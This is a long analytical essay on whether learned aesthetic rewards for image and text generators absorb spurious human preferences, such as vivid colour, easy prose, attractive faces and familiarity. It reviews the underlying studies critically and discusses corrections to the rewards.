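Ban and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the Arena reward's training pictures, but the changes were probably too small to teach it to ignore colour. They changed brightness, contrast and saturation by at most 5% each, and added a slight hue shift and faint noise. The step from natural colour to the 1.2 peak is four times as large as the biggest of these changes in saturation.

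The example above gives a rough idea of the effect. If saturation is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.2, its variance is 0.03. A random factor between 0.95 and 1.05 adds a variance of about 0.0007. In a simple linear model, this noise reduces the weight on saturation to 0.03 / 0.0307, or about 98% of what it was. The Arena reward therefore probably still reflects almost all of any preference its voters had for colour. Such noise is more useful against very small signals, such as a faint tint that happens to mark one generator's pictures. Ban and colleagues' ablation study, which tests parts of their method by removing or replacing them, doesn't cover this step.

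They also went through 205 failures of a generator trained with this reward and others, and found two recurring faults, garbled lettering and a drift towards photographic realism. Excess colour was not one of them. This is only weak evidence that the Arena reward does not push colour too far, because the other rewards may have limited the effect.

A reward that ignored saturation would give up some of what people like, and how much depends on the generator. In the example, the average picture would stay at 1.0, and people would prefer an otherwise identical picture at 1.2 in only 55% of comparisons. That is a much smaller loss than the overshoot causes. But if a generator's pictures started at 0.6, they would stay there, and people would prefer the version at 1.2 in 86% of comparisons. FLUX.1 Fill may be closer to this second case because its output is plain.

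Showing raters some pictures beyond the peak would be better than either option. If the training pairs in the example included copies at 1.5 and 1.8, people would reject most of them, and a reward able to fit a curve would learn where the preference peaks. It would still favour more vivid colour up to that point, but would no longer wrongly extend the preference beyond it.

Vivid output alone is poor evidence that a reward has gone wrong, because a generator can produce oversaturated images before it is trained on a reward. After the main training of Krea 2, Lee and colleagues trained the generator further on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic images. They say this was particularly helpful against the "high-saturation and texture issues" common in earlier versions, though they publish no measurements of the change. This stage came before the generator was trained on preferences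 or on an aesthetic reward, so overshoot from such a reward can't explain the saturation it corrected. Lee and colleagues had also tried to keep AI-made pictures out of the first stage of training, which makes it less likely that Krea 2 copied the look from other generators.

An earlier model made with Krea is a rough test of whether people always choose the generator with more vivid colour. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement says the model was trained to avoid oversaturated textures and the "AI look". BFL, which released the model, says it matches the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in tests of human preference. If vivid colour reliably won votes, that training should have put the model at a disadvantage. But the announcement gives no figures, and the model's greater realism may have made up for weaker colour.

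The evidence supports a real but limited taste for vivid colour. People rate photographs of natural scenes highest at or somewhat above the original chroma, with a peak near 1.2 times the original in the most detailed experiment, and they rate them lower at 1.8 times. These are averages, so some people may prefer 1.0 or 1.4. All twenty participants in the most detailed experiment worked or studied at one Dutch company, so the peak may differ in other countries. The experiments also did not test paintings, illustrations or invented scenes, which are much of what people ask image generators to make. For ordinary photographs, a reward that favours slightly stronger colour probably matches popular taste, but one that still increases at nearly twice the original chroma does not.

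## Do readers really prefer easy prose?

When people quickly choose what to read, they tend to pick simply written text, though on real news sites the effect is very small. It is less clear whether they enjoy easy writing more once they have read it, or value it more a month later. These distinctions matter for a learned aesthetic reward because raters usually read two passages once and pick one on the spot.

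### Ease and difficulty

Processing fluency is the felt ease of perceiving or understanding something. In 2004, Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that this ease is pleasant in itself, and that people attribute the pleasure to whatever they are looking at or reading. If so, people should like a sentence more when it is easier to take in. *Processing Bias* (Renoult and Mendelson, 2019) reviews experiments that fit this idea. People prefer circles that stand out from their background to faint ones. They also find the same text more pleasant, and trust it more, when its print contrasts strongly with the page, so the extra liking doesn't come from the writing.

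How easy a text is to read depends partly on the reader. A sonnet with inverted word order may be hard for someone who last read a poem at school and easy for someone who teaches poetry. So the theory predicts only that people like what is easy for them, which may not be simple writing.

Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr proposed a rival account in 2015, in which ease explains people's first, automatic reaction but not their response if they keep paying attention. Working out a difficult passage interests readers and can make them like it more than an easy one, but failing to work it out leaves them confused. An easy passage may become boring because it leaves nothing to work out.

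Some research on poetry supports the rival account. In *Parallelisms and deviations*, people gave poems higher aesthetic ratings than proverbs or humorous couplets, but found them hardest to understand. This is hard to explain if people simply like what they understand easily. But the poems also had the most parallelism (repeated patterns such as rhyme and metre), which can make lines easier to take in even when their meaning is obscure. People may also expect more from a poem than from a proverb, so the comparison doesn't show that difficulty itself made people like the poems more.

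In *Beyond the words*, Chaudhuri, Pickering and colleagues (2024) asked 129 people to rate 36 poems for clarity, surprise, aesthetic appeal and other qualities. The best predictors of how creative readers found a poem were its aesthetic appeal, how much it surprised them and how pleasant it made them feel. Clarity was not among them, although a reader can find a poem creative without liking it. *Neural substrates of ambiguity and beauty in haiku poetry* reports that people's ratings of a haiku depend partly on their attitude to ambiguity.

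Both accounts predict that easy text will do well when people decide quickly. Their predictions differ for readers who have the time, skill and patience to work through harder text.

### What people click on

News sites produce a great deal of evidence about quick decisions by showing different visitors different headlines for the same story and counting the clicks. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) analysed 7,371 of these tests run by the *Washington Post* in 2021 and 2022, and 22,664 run by Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories, between 2013 and 2015. They scored each headline for simplicity, based on how common its words were and how informal, short and readable it was. They measured readability with the Flesch formula, which gives a lower score to text with longer sentences or more syllables per word.

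Shulman and colleagues compared the simplest headline in each test with the most complex one. The simpler headline tended to do better when the gap in simplicity was larger. The correlation was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy, which means simplicity explained about 0.3% and 0.05% of the variation in the difference in clicks. Shulman and colleagues point out that small effects add up on a large site. They estimate that a rise in the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring the *Post* more than 200,000 extra readers, though they did not measure a rise of that size.

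These tests also leave some doubt about whether simplicity caused the extra clicks. The sites assigned headlines to visitors at random, so when one headline got reliably more clicks than another, the wording caused the difference. But editors wrote the headlines, and a simpler one could also be vaguer or more alarming. Shulman and colleagues corrected for differences in content, but no correction can cover every difference between two headlines.

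Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same Upworthy archive. The two headlines in each pair had the same story and picture. Their statistical model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so its results convert directly into the chance that a headline with a given feature beats one without it, if the two are equal on the other features in the model:

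| Feature of the headline | Chance of more clicks |
|---|---|
| Easier to read by the Flesch formula | 50.5% |
| Longer | 51.8% |
| Contains a negative emotion word | 54.5% |
| Contains "I", "me", "my" or similar | 56.0% |

The figure for readability is not statistically different from 50%. Gligorić and colleagues had predicted that easier headlines would do worse, and they found no support for that either. Their measure is cruder than the one Shulman and colleagues used, because it records which headline is easier but not by how much, and it leaves out how common the words are. The two results are compatible if simple wording helps slightly, but not if it is a major reason why people click.

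Shulman and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment where they controlled the wording. They showed ten headlines to 524 people recruited online and asked which story they would read. Half the participants saw some of the headlines in simple wording, and the other half saw the same headlines in complex wording. When the wording was simple, 69% of participants chose one of these headlines, compared with 44% when it was complex. A few minutes later, participants were also better at recognising phrases from the simple versions. Shulman and colleagues conclude that people skip over complex headlines and give their attention to simpler ones.

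This experiment is close to the causal test for a spurious cue, because the wording changed while the story stayed the same. It shows that simplicity does affect which headlines general readers choose. But participants never read the stories, so the result can't show that they would have enjoyed the simply written ones more. It also doesn't show how far simplification could go before people began to find it childish, which a developer would need to know to avoid overshooting, as can happen with colour.

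Professional writers responded differently. Shulman and colleagues gave the same task to 249 people who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, nearly half of them current or former journalists. The wording didn't significantly affect which headlines they chose or how well they remembered them. They also remembered more overall than the general readers did. They may have read with unusual care, since they knew one of the researchers would present the results at the webinar.

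But care doesn't explain how they did on another task. Asked to pick the winner in each of six pairs of real *Post* headlines, they got about three right, no better than guessing. One possible reason the groups differed, based on fluency theory, is that people who work with complex sentences every day may not find them difficult.

### Poems that people find easy

The best-known evidence on enjoyment is Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, published in November 2024. Davis (2024) reports in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that they took five fairly short and not very famous poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each, however good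 or bad.

In the first experiment, 1,634 participants, according to Smithsonian Magazine, each read five poems by one poet and five AI imitations and tried to tell them apart. They did slightly worse than chance. In the second, 696 participants, according to The Decoder, rated ten poems on 14 scales, such as beauty, rhythm, originality and profundity. They tended to prefer the AI poems. The label also affected the ratings. People rated poems lower when they believed an AI had written them, so a liking for AI can't explain why the imitations did well.

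Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained more often that the human poems didn't "make sense". Many then seem to have reasoned that a poem they liked must be by a person. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they had to identify.

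Davis, a computer scientist, thinks the AI poems are dreadful but agrees that ease explains why people liked them. His description of the poems suggests that other features could have contributed:

- **Rhyme and metre.** Nearly all the AI poems have a regular beat, and most have four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. Davis could identify about 88% of both the AI poems and the human ones with a rule based on little more than stanza length and rhyme scheme.
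- **Language.** Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, while most of the imitations used modern words.
- **Borrowed lines.** One AI poem consisted of lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and two others began with famous lines by Byron and Emily Dickinson.

Porter and Machery did not vary rhythm, rhyme and difficulty separately. A reader who likes a steady beat and clear rhyme could prefer the AI poems even if they were as hard to understand as the originals. The Chaucer poems raise a different problem, since a modern reader who can't follow Middle English doesn't necessarily prefer simple poems.

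Davis suggests that the human writers might have done better if the researchers had used more accessible poets, such as Henry Longfellow, Rudyard Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker. Including them would be a useful test of whether people liked the imitations because they were easy. If so, accessible human poems should close much of the gap.

Besides giving the AI poems credit for clarity, readers found them more inspiring, meaningful, moving and profound, according to the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, but Davis found hardly a single original or interesting thought in all fifty. One of these judgements may be wrong, or people who enjoyed a poem may have rated it higher on every scale. A developer might ask raters about depth as well, hoping to stop a reward from favouring easy writing, but may therefore get much the same answer to both questions.

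ChatGPT-3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. The experiments are better evidence about how occasional readers respond to clear, regular verse than about the poems current models write.

### Two kinds of reader

Lay readers' taste in fiction may be more complicated than a preference for simplicity. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, range of themes and changes of mood.

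Marco and colleagues then built a separate model of each reader's taste. They added up the reader's ratings of each story, paired stories with different totals and calculated how the two differed on each feature. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these differences which story the reader had preferred. They then sorted the readers into two groups based on how much each feature contributed to the predictions of each reader's model.

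The sorting didn't use readers' backgrounds, but most of the lay readers fell into one group and most of the critics and professional writers into the other. Creative writing students were split between the two. In the mainly lay group, the important features were readability, variety of vocabulary, sentence length and grammatical complexity. In the mainly expert group, they were range of themes, variation in sentence length, variety of rhetorical devices and movement of feeling.

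A feature's importance does not show whether readers wanted more or less of it, so Marco and colleagues inferred the direction from the texts each group tended to prefer. Business students, who made up most of the lay readers, preferred film synopses by a small language model to ones by ordinary human writers slightly more often than not. The model's synopses had fewer long words but longer sentences (28 words on average, compared with 25) and more complex grammar. If these readers liked the features that set the model's synopses apart, they liked easy words in long, complex sentences.

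Even this conclusion depends on doubtful measurements. The SMOG readability score counts long words in a sample of 30 sentences, but a synopsis of about 80 words has only three or four sentences. The vocabulary measure divides the number of words by a count of passages, so it can't be negative, yet the published averages are about −646 for the human writers' synopses and −239 for the model's. Marco and colleagues interpret the model's higher average as richer vocabulary, but negative values more likely mean that the calculation went wrong.

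In one dataset, the experts strongly preferred stories from *The New Yorker* to stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. On a scale where positive numbers mean a cheerful tone, the magazine's stories averaged −0.12 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.74. The tone also varied about twice as much within the magazine's stories, and neighbouring sentences were less alike. This fits the idea that practised readers tolerate, or even enjoy, making connections themselves. But the stories differ in many other ways, and Marco and colleagues say their method can't establish which features caused the preferences.

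Some of the individual models also had very little training data. Each creative writing student rated only 13 stories, which make at most 78 pairs, and each story appears in up to 12 of them. That is a weak basis for estimating the importance of 17 features.

More seriously, lay readers and experts never judged the same texts in these datasets. A feature can help predict a preference only if the stories differ in it, and a theme has little room to develop in 80 words. The critics read longer pieces and answered questions about creativity. The difference between the two groups of readers might therefore reflect what people read and what researchers asked them, as well as differences in taste. Marco and colleagues argue that the pattern is stable because it appears across varied datasets, but that variety can't rule out this explanation without texts that both lay readers and experts judged.

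### Judging after one reading

The best-supported claim is that general readers *choose* easy text. The effect is clear when researchers control the wording but tiny when editors write the headlines. Some evidence suggests that people with little experience of a kind of writing *enjoy* it more when it is easy, at least on first reading. But the poetry experiments changed too many things at once to show how much of the enjoyment came from ease.

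These studies provide almost no evidence about whether readers later *value* easy writing more than difficult writing. The memory test for headlines took place within minutes and measured recognition, not liking. Gligorić and colleagues cite research in which the more successful literary works were less readable. This is weak evidence against the idea that easier writing is more successful in the long run, because success also depends on reputation, and complex books may succeed for reasons other than their complexity.

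A reward trained on immediate choices could miss changes in readers' preferences after rereading. Suppose an easy poem has a score of 1 for most readers, however often they read it, while a difficult poem has a score of 0 on first reading and 2 after several readings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who vote after one reading choose the easy poem 73% of the time, and raters who vote after several choose it only 27% of the time. A reward trained on the first set of votes would predict new first-reading votes very well, and a language model trained on that reward would write easier poems. The reversal would not appear in the training data, because the raters voted only after their first reading.

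How much this matters depends on what the writing is for. Most people read a news summary or an answer about a train ticket once, so a reward that favours clear wording there probably favours something they want. Someone who asks for a poem to read at a wedding, or a story to keep, may care more about whether they still like it on the fifth reading, and a vote after the first reading is weak evidence of that.

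## Does liking an attractive face count as liking the picture?

A reader who enjoys an easy poem is at least responding to the poem, but someone who picks one portrait over another may be responding to the looks of the person it shows. The vote still counts in the picture's favor, even though those looks may have little to do with how well the picture is made.

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, distinguished a beautiful thing from a beautiful representation of a thing. He thought art showed its superiority when it beautifully represented things that would be ugly in nature, such as diseases or the devastation of war. He excluded only disgusting things, because a picture of something disgusting affects us as the object itself would. Few unattractive faces are disgusting, so on Kant's view a portrait of an unattractive face can be beautiful.

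Scruton (1981), in *Photography and Representation*, argued that a painting can be beautiful even if its subject isn't, but that people who find a photograph beautiful must find something beautiful in its subject. His reason was that a painter decides how to present a subject, while an ideal photograph only records how the subject looked. This ideal leaves out much of what real photographers do, such as choosing the light, the angle and the moment. His argument also doesn't cover generated faces, even photorealistic ones, because there was no sitter to record.

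### Forty-seven people rank faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people judge a picture separately from the face in it. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told participants that AI had made all the faces, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants also rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

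The main test compares only the two real photographs in each set, since neither can contain a generator's mistakes. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the lower-ranked photograph's attractiveness rating from the higher-ranked one's and averaged the differences across sets. These averages tended to be positive under both instructions. If attractiveness had no bearing on the rankings, the averages would scatter around zero, and the probability of a result at least this strong would be 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference.

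The evidence that the link is stronger for aesthetic preference is less secure, because its p-value of 0.028 comes from a test that looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. Testing in both directions would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiar faces had no significant advantage.

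To see how this could affect a public leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues turned the rankings into simulated contests between real and AI-made faces. They scored the contests with Elo, a chess rating system in which the winner takes points from the loser, and more points if the win was unexpected. In the main pairing, the AI faces averaged 67.9 for attractiveness and the real faces 34.1. The AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. In the reverse pairing, the real faces were more attractive, by 63.5 to 53.7, but led by only 12 points.

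| Faces compared | Ranked by fidelity | Ranked by aesthetic preference |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive AI faces, less attractive real ones | AI ahead by 117 | AI ahead by 131 |
| Attractive real faces, less attractive AI ones | AI ahead by 3 | Real ahead by 24 |

Changing the instruction makes little practical difference in the main pairing. A lead of 117 points means winning 66% of comparisons, and a lead of 131 means winning 68%.

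The gap in attractiveness is 34 points in one pairing and 10 in the other, so the two are not symmetrical. If the Elo lead changes steadily with the gap, every ten points of attractiveness adds about 31 Elo points, and an AI face would lead an equally attractive real one by about 19. Real photographs therefore had no advantage, even when the question was about fidelity. One explanation is that participants could hardly tell real faces from AI ones but still had to rank them, so they may have chosen by attractiveness when they couldn't judge fidelity. That would be a milder bias than preferring an attractive face with obvious faults.

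The study has other weaknesses. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have rated it more generously. This bias would matter even more for the simulated leaderboard, because the researchers used those ratings to choose which faces competed. Among the celebrity photographs, the more flattering picture may also have better lighting or more careful retouching. Mannering and colleagues confirmed that none of the real photographs carried a "blurry" label, but photographs differ in other ways too. With 47 participants, the study can detect a link between looks and rankings but can't measure its size precisely.

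### Can people judge the picture alone?

An experiment can avoid confusing an attractive face with a better photograph by changing only the face. In *Let's put a smile on that face*, Valuch, Pelowski and colleagues (2023) made a neutral and a slightly smiling version of 80 computer-generated portraits, altering only the area around the mouth. They showed each of 112 participants only one version of each portrait, and told them to judge the beauty of the image and not so much the attractiveness of the person.

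The smile raised ratings of the image's beauty as well as the person's attractiveness. Light, background and framing were the same in both versions, so the change in the face must have caused the difference. This is better causal evidence than the celebrity rankings, though it concerns expression and not looks in general.

Participants separated the two judgements to some extent. The average correlation between a participant's ratings of the picture's beauty and the face's attractiveness was 0.37 in one experiment and 0.41 in the second, so each rating accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. The participants, recruited through the University of Vienna, also found European-looking faces of the opposite gender more attractive than Asian-looking ones, but this didn't affect their ratings of the images. Valuch and colleagues suspect that the correlation would be lower for more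 varied pictures, because their portraits all had similar framing.

Participants who rewarded the smile may still have been following the instruction. A portrait photographer waits for the right expression, so a smile can be part of making a good picture. Bone structure is harder to credit to the photographer, but an image generator produces the whole picture, including the face. If a prompt asks only for "a woman reading on a train", choosing an attractive woman is a little like casting a film, and people who like the result may reasonably give the generator credit for it.

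How long people look also seems to matter. Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Face Attractiveness versus Artistic Beauty in Art Portraits*, had 20 people rate 100 painted portraits for the sitter's attractiveness and another 20 rate them for artistic beauty. Participants saw each painting for a twentieth of a second, and later for three seconds. Ratings from the short and long viewings correlated at 0.92 for attractiveness but only 0.57 for artistic beauty. People seem to need little more than a glance to judge a sitter's attractiveness, but longer to judge a painting's beauty. On the longer viewing, average attractiveness ratings also fell slightly, while those for artistic beauty tended to rise. But the long viewing always came second, so some of the change may come from seeing the paintings again.

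Even with three seconds to look at a portrait, people may not separate the sitter's attractiveness from the painting's beauty very much. On a scale from 0 to 1, Jean-François Millet's portrait of Louise-Antoinette Feuardent scored 0.58 for attractiveness and 0.56 for artistic beauty. Thomas Gainsborough's portrait of the Reverend Samuel Kilderbee scored 0.24 and 0.31.

If this applies to generated pictures, quick ratings will give a developer more information about the faces than about the pictures. Mannering and colleagues found less bias among participants who spent longer on the survey, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

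### When is it a mistake?

Attractiveness passes the causal test, and the preference for it doesn't seem limited to a few people, since it appears both in an online sample and among participants in Vienna. But when raters are judging fidelity, marking down a plain face for its plainness is a mistake even if most of them do it, because a plain face with convincing skin, eyes and hair is as faithful an image as a handsome one.

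Pick-a-Pic asked raters for their personal preference, so a rater who chose the more attractive face answered correctly, and a reward that predicts that choice works as intended. "Aesthetic preference" is ambiguous, because a rater could take it to mean the quality of the depiction or the appeal of everything in the picture. A later section discusses whether the question put to raters should decide what counts as spurious in general.

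Mannering and colleagues attribute the mistake to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to the judgement of another. Psychologists usually study it in judgements of character, such as whether an attractive stranger seems kinder or more intelligent. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested the effect with 462 faces and 2,748 raters. They ran each face through a beauty filter to compare ratings of the same person at two levels of attractiveness.

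With a halo effect on fidelity, an attractive face would make the picture itself seem sharper or more real. A rater might instead see that two pictures are equally sharp and still choose the one with the more attractive face. Clearer instructions might correct that choice, but they would do less to correct a false impression of sharpness.

Evidence on whether attractive faces look more real is mixed. Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025), in *Too beautiful to be fake*, showed 150 people 109 photographs of real faces and told them that some were AI-generated. Participants were less likely to judge the attractive faces artificial. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, men showed this simple pattern, but women found both very attractive and very unattractive faces more real. In an earlier experiment with 610 participants,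 reported in PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023), attractive and smooth-skinned faces were less likely to seem human, though the researchers hadn't told participants that any of the faces were artificial.

### From raters to rewards

Mannering and colleagues also tested whether rewards favour attractive faces. They took 100 celebrity portraits and used an image-editing network to vary 40 features, including age, hair colour and nose shape. They made four versions of each portrait for each feature, which gave 16,000 images. One of the features was "attractive", which the network had learned from labels that people gave to celebrity photographs. The researchers then measured how closely each reward's scores followed the strength of each edit. The rewards included MPS, another reward trained on people's choices, and HPSv2.1, a later version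 of HPSv2.

| Reward | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Rank of "attractive" among 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

The bias in the first four rewards remained when the researchers changed the input captions, but ImageReward's bias disappeared when an AI system wrote a separate caption for each picture.

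The "attractive" edit could also make a face look younger or smooth away flaws in the image, and PickScore rose almost as strongly with the "young" edit (0.56). Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five whose training included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections. This corresponds to about 12% of the variation in the scores, some of which could be due to better photography.

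For comparison, they tested two models that they describe as not trained on human preferences, CLIP and Schuhmann's aesthetic predictor. "Attractive" was not among the top five features for either. But Schuhmann's predictor did learn from people's ratings, so that comparison is flawed. If anything, its result suggests that training on people's judgements doesn't always make attractiveness the strongest influence. The pictures, the raters or the task may also matter.

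The harm is clearest when a user asks for a face that isn't attractive. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts to raise the picture's HPSv2.1 score. After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of pictures from one generator, PixArt-α, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward had risen even though the pictures matched the prompt less well. The attractiveness figures are a neural network's estimates, not people's ratings, but the change is very large.

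If the user asks for a plain face, a reward that favours a handsome one is wrong, even if raters truly prefer attractive faces. The instructions for HPD v2 may have contributed to this error, since a reward that learned to put appeal before the prompt would make it.

In a smaller test with 300 pictures, the same procedure also changed the people shown. According to a classifier, 61 faces went from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

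### Taking the face out of the score

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting a reward after training. If S is a picture's original score and A is its estimated attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose the two β values so that the corrected score carries as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For each generator, they fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures and tested it on another 9,000. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

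Across four rewards and five generators, the correlations before correction ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. These are much lower than for the edited portraits, because ordinary pictures differ in many other ways. Attractiveness therefore has a modest influence on most scores, though a generator trained to raise the score can still exploit it.

The correction may also remove some real quality. Misaligned eyes make a face less attractive and are also a fault in the picture, so the correction restores some of the score a generator loses for drawing them badly. HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness is 0.35 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, and only 0.09 for the much newer FLUX.2. This difference would be expected if the older generator's faults lowered both attractiveness and HPSv3's score, but PickScore does not show the same pattern.

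The correction is intended to make the score depend on attractiveness only when the prompt explicitly requests it. This suits a leaderboard meant to measure how well generators draw, but it suits a product less well if its users like attractive faces and leave the choice of face to the generator. Many prompts, such as "a film star at a premiere", also imply something about looks without mentioning them, and a single correction for all of a generator's pictures can't account for that.

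Developers could instead try to keep the bias out of the votes. ImageReward's annotators described the pictures in writing and rated their quality before ranking them. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this may have made the annotators spend longer on each picture and think more about its quality, but haven't yet tested the idea.

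## Does familiarity make people like a work, and is that liking less real?

People often like a thing more after they have encountered it a few times, even if nobody praises it and they don't remember encountering it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and Robert Zajonc made it famous in 1968. It could affect learned aesthetic rewards because raters have already seen many thousands of other pictures before they compare each pair.

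Much of the research uses material with little meaning, such as polygons, nonsense words and characters from scripts that participants can't read. This lets researchers control what people have seen before, but makes the results harder to apply to art. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to everyday life, in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products. Each extra viewing raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03.

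In a 1989 review of two decades of research, Robert Bornstein found that repetition tends to increase liking at first and then reduce it as people become bored. Montoya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017 after fitting 268 curves from 81 articles. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) report in *Discovery Dynamics* that those curves bent the other way for sound.

Sguerra and colleagues nevertheless found that interest in new songs rose and then fell with repeated exposure, using records from the music service Deezer. They took seven albums released on one day in November 2021 and followed about 125,000 people who came across at least one of the 124 songs 40 times within two months. They counted playing a song for at least 30 seconds as a sign of interest, which peaked at about the 12th encounter. For classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, interest only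 declined.

On the published curve, the chance that someone kept listening rose very slightly, from about 79% at the second encounter to 79.5% at the twelfth, then fell to about 75% by the fortieth. Most of these listeners were fans who liked the songs from the start, so people with no prior interest might change more. Skipping a song is also only a rough sign of not liking it.

### Ease, safety and boredom

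One of several competing explanations is that repetition increases processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a work, and they mistake that ease for merit. Another is learned safety, the idea that an unfamiliar thing might be dangerous and each harmless encounter makes it more welcome.

Neither explains why liking eventually falls. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed two opposing processes, in which familiarity raises liking and boredom lowers it. This fits the usual rise and fall, but it could also fit almost any other result. If liking only rises, a supporter can say that boredom hasn't set in yet, and if it only falls, that people were already past the peak. Sguerra and colleagues cite a review in which 50 of 57 studies of music fit the theory, but that count includes studies that found only the rise or only the fall.

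Whether the liking seems real depends on which of these explanations is right. If people misread ease as merit, they are mistaken about the picture, because the ease comes from their having seen it before. They are making no mistake if the picture has simply become more welcome to them.

### Impressionists in a lecture hall

Cutting (2003) asked whether mere exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. He took 66 works from the collection of the French painter Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with another by the same artist, of similar date, style and subject. To estimate how often people would have come across each work, he and an assistant searched the libraries of Cornell University for 20 months. They found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, and a few works appeared only twice.

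He then showed pairs to several groups and asked which picture they liked better:

| Group | Pairs shown | Chose the more often reproduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| 166 students | 66 | 59% |
| 19 academic staff and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 112 other students | 25 | 58% |
| Children aged 6 to 9 | 24 | 51% |

The first group of students said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Their preference for the more often reproduced ones was just as strong among those who had never taken an art history course.

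Publishers may reproduce better paintings more often, so the adults could have been responding to quality. The children showed no preference for the more often reproduced paintings, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Their choices weren't random, since different age groups agreed with one another and seemed to like brighter colours. But people may learn to recognise quality in a painting as they grow up.

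Cutting therefore changed students' exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures on perception, he showed slides of a dozen or so paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the whole course, students saw the less reproduced painting in each of 51 pairs four times and the other once. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) reports that these students preferred the less reproduced paintings more often than students who hadn't seen the slides.

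In the 14 colour pairs by Caillebotte, Cézanne and Degas, for example, the better-known picture received an average of 61% of choices in the first study and 52% after the lectures. Its share fell in 13 of the 14 pairs. Caillebotte painted two versions of workmen scraping a floor, and support for the better-known one fell from 77% to 41%.

In a Bradley–Terry model, a fall from 61% to 52% narrows the gap between two scores by about 0.37 points. The first study used different students two years earlier, but the pictures were the same, so the quality of the pictures can't explain the change. The lectures don't show that exposure caused all of the original preference, though. Quality and exposure could both have contributed.

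### Does exposure help bad paintings too?

If people come to like any picture they see repeatedly, the paintings they admire may owe their reputation to little more than frequent display. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested this with the work of John Everett Millais, a leading English painter of the 19th century, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics".

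According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw paintings by Kinkade and Millais in class over seven weeks, some paintings more often than others. They then rated all 60 images on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their ratings of the Millais paintings didn't change significantly.

This would separate the effect of exposure from that of merit, because exposure alone should have made people like Kinkade's paintings more, as it had with those of the lesser-known Impressionists. Meskin and colleagues suggest that the first few viewings may not reveal how garish Kinkade's colours are or how hackneyed his imagery is. On this view, repetition helps people judge a painting instead of just making them like it more. A reward trained on first impressions could then favour pictures that people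 would later tire of, as it could favour an easy poem over one that improves with rereading.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. In his reply, *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one bad painter can't represent all bad art, and says the experiment needed at least two painters of each kind, all from the same period. Meskin and colleagues chose landscapes by Millais that roughly matched Kinkade's subjects and colours, but the two painters still differ in many ways besides merit. According to Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms*, more participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade.

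Boredom could explain the fall in liking for Kinkade's paintings without any judgement of quality. Cutting's 2003 paper reports that in six of nine studies that Bornstein reviewed, exposure had a stronger effect on liking for complex material than for simple material. If Kinkade's paintings are simpler than Millais's, or more like one another, students may have tired of them sooner.
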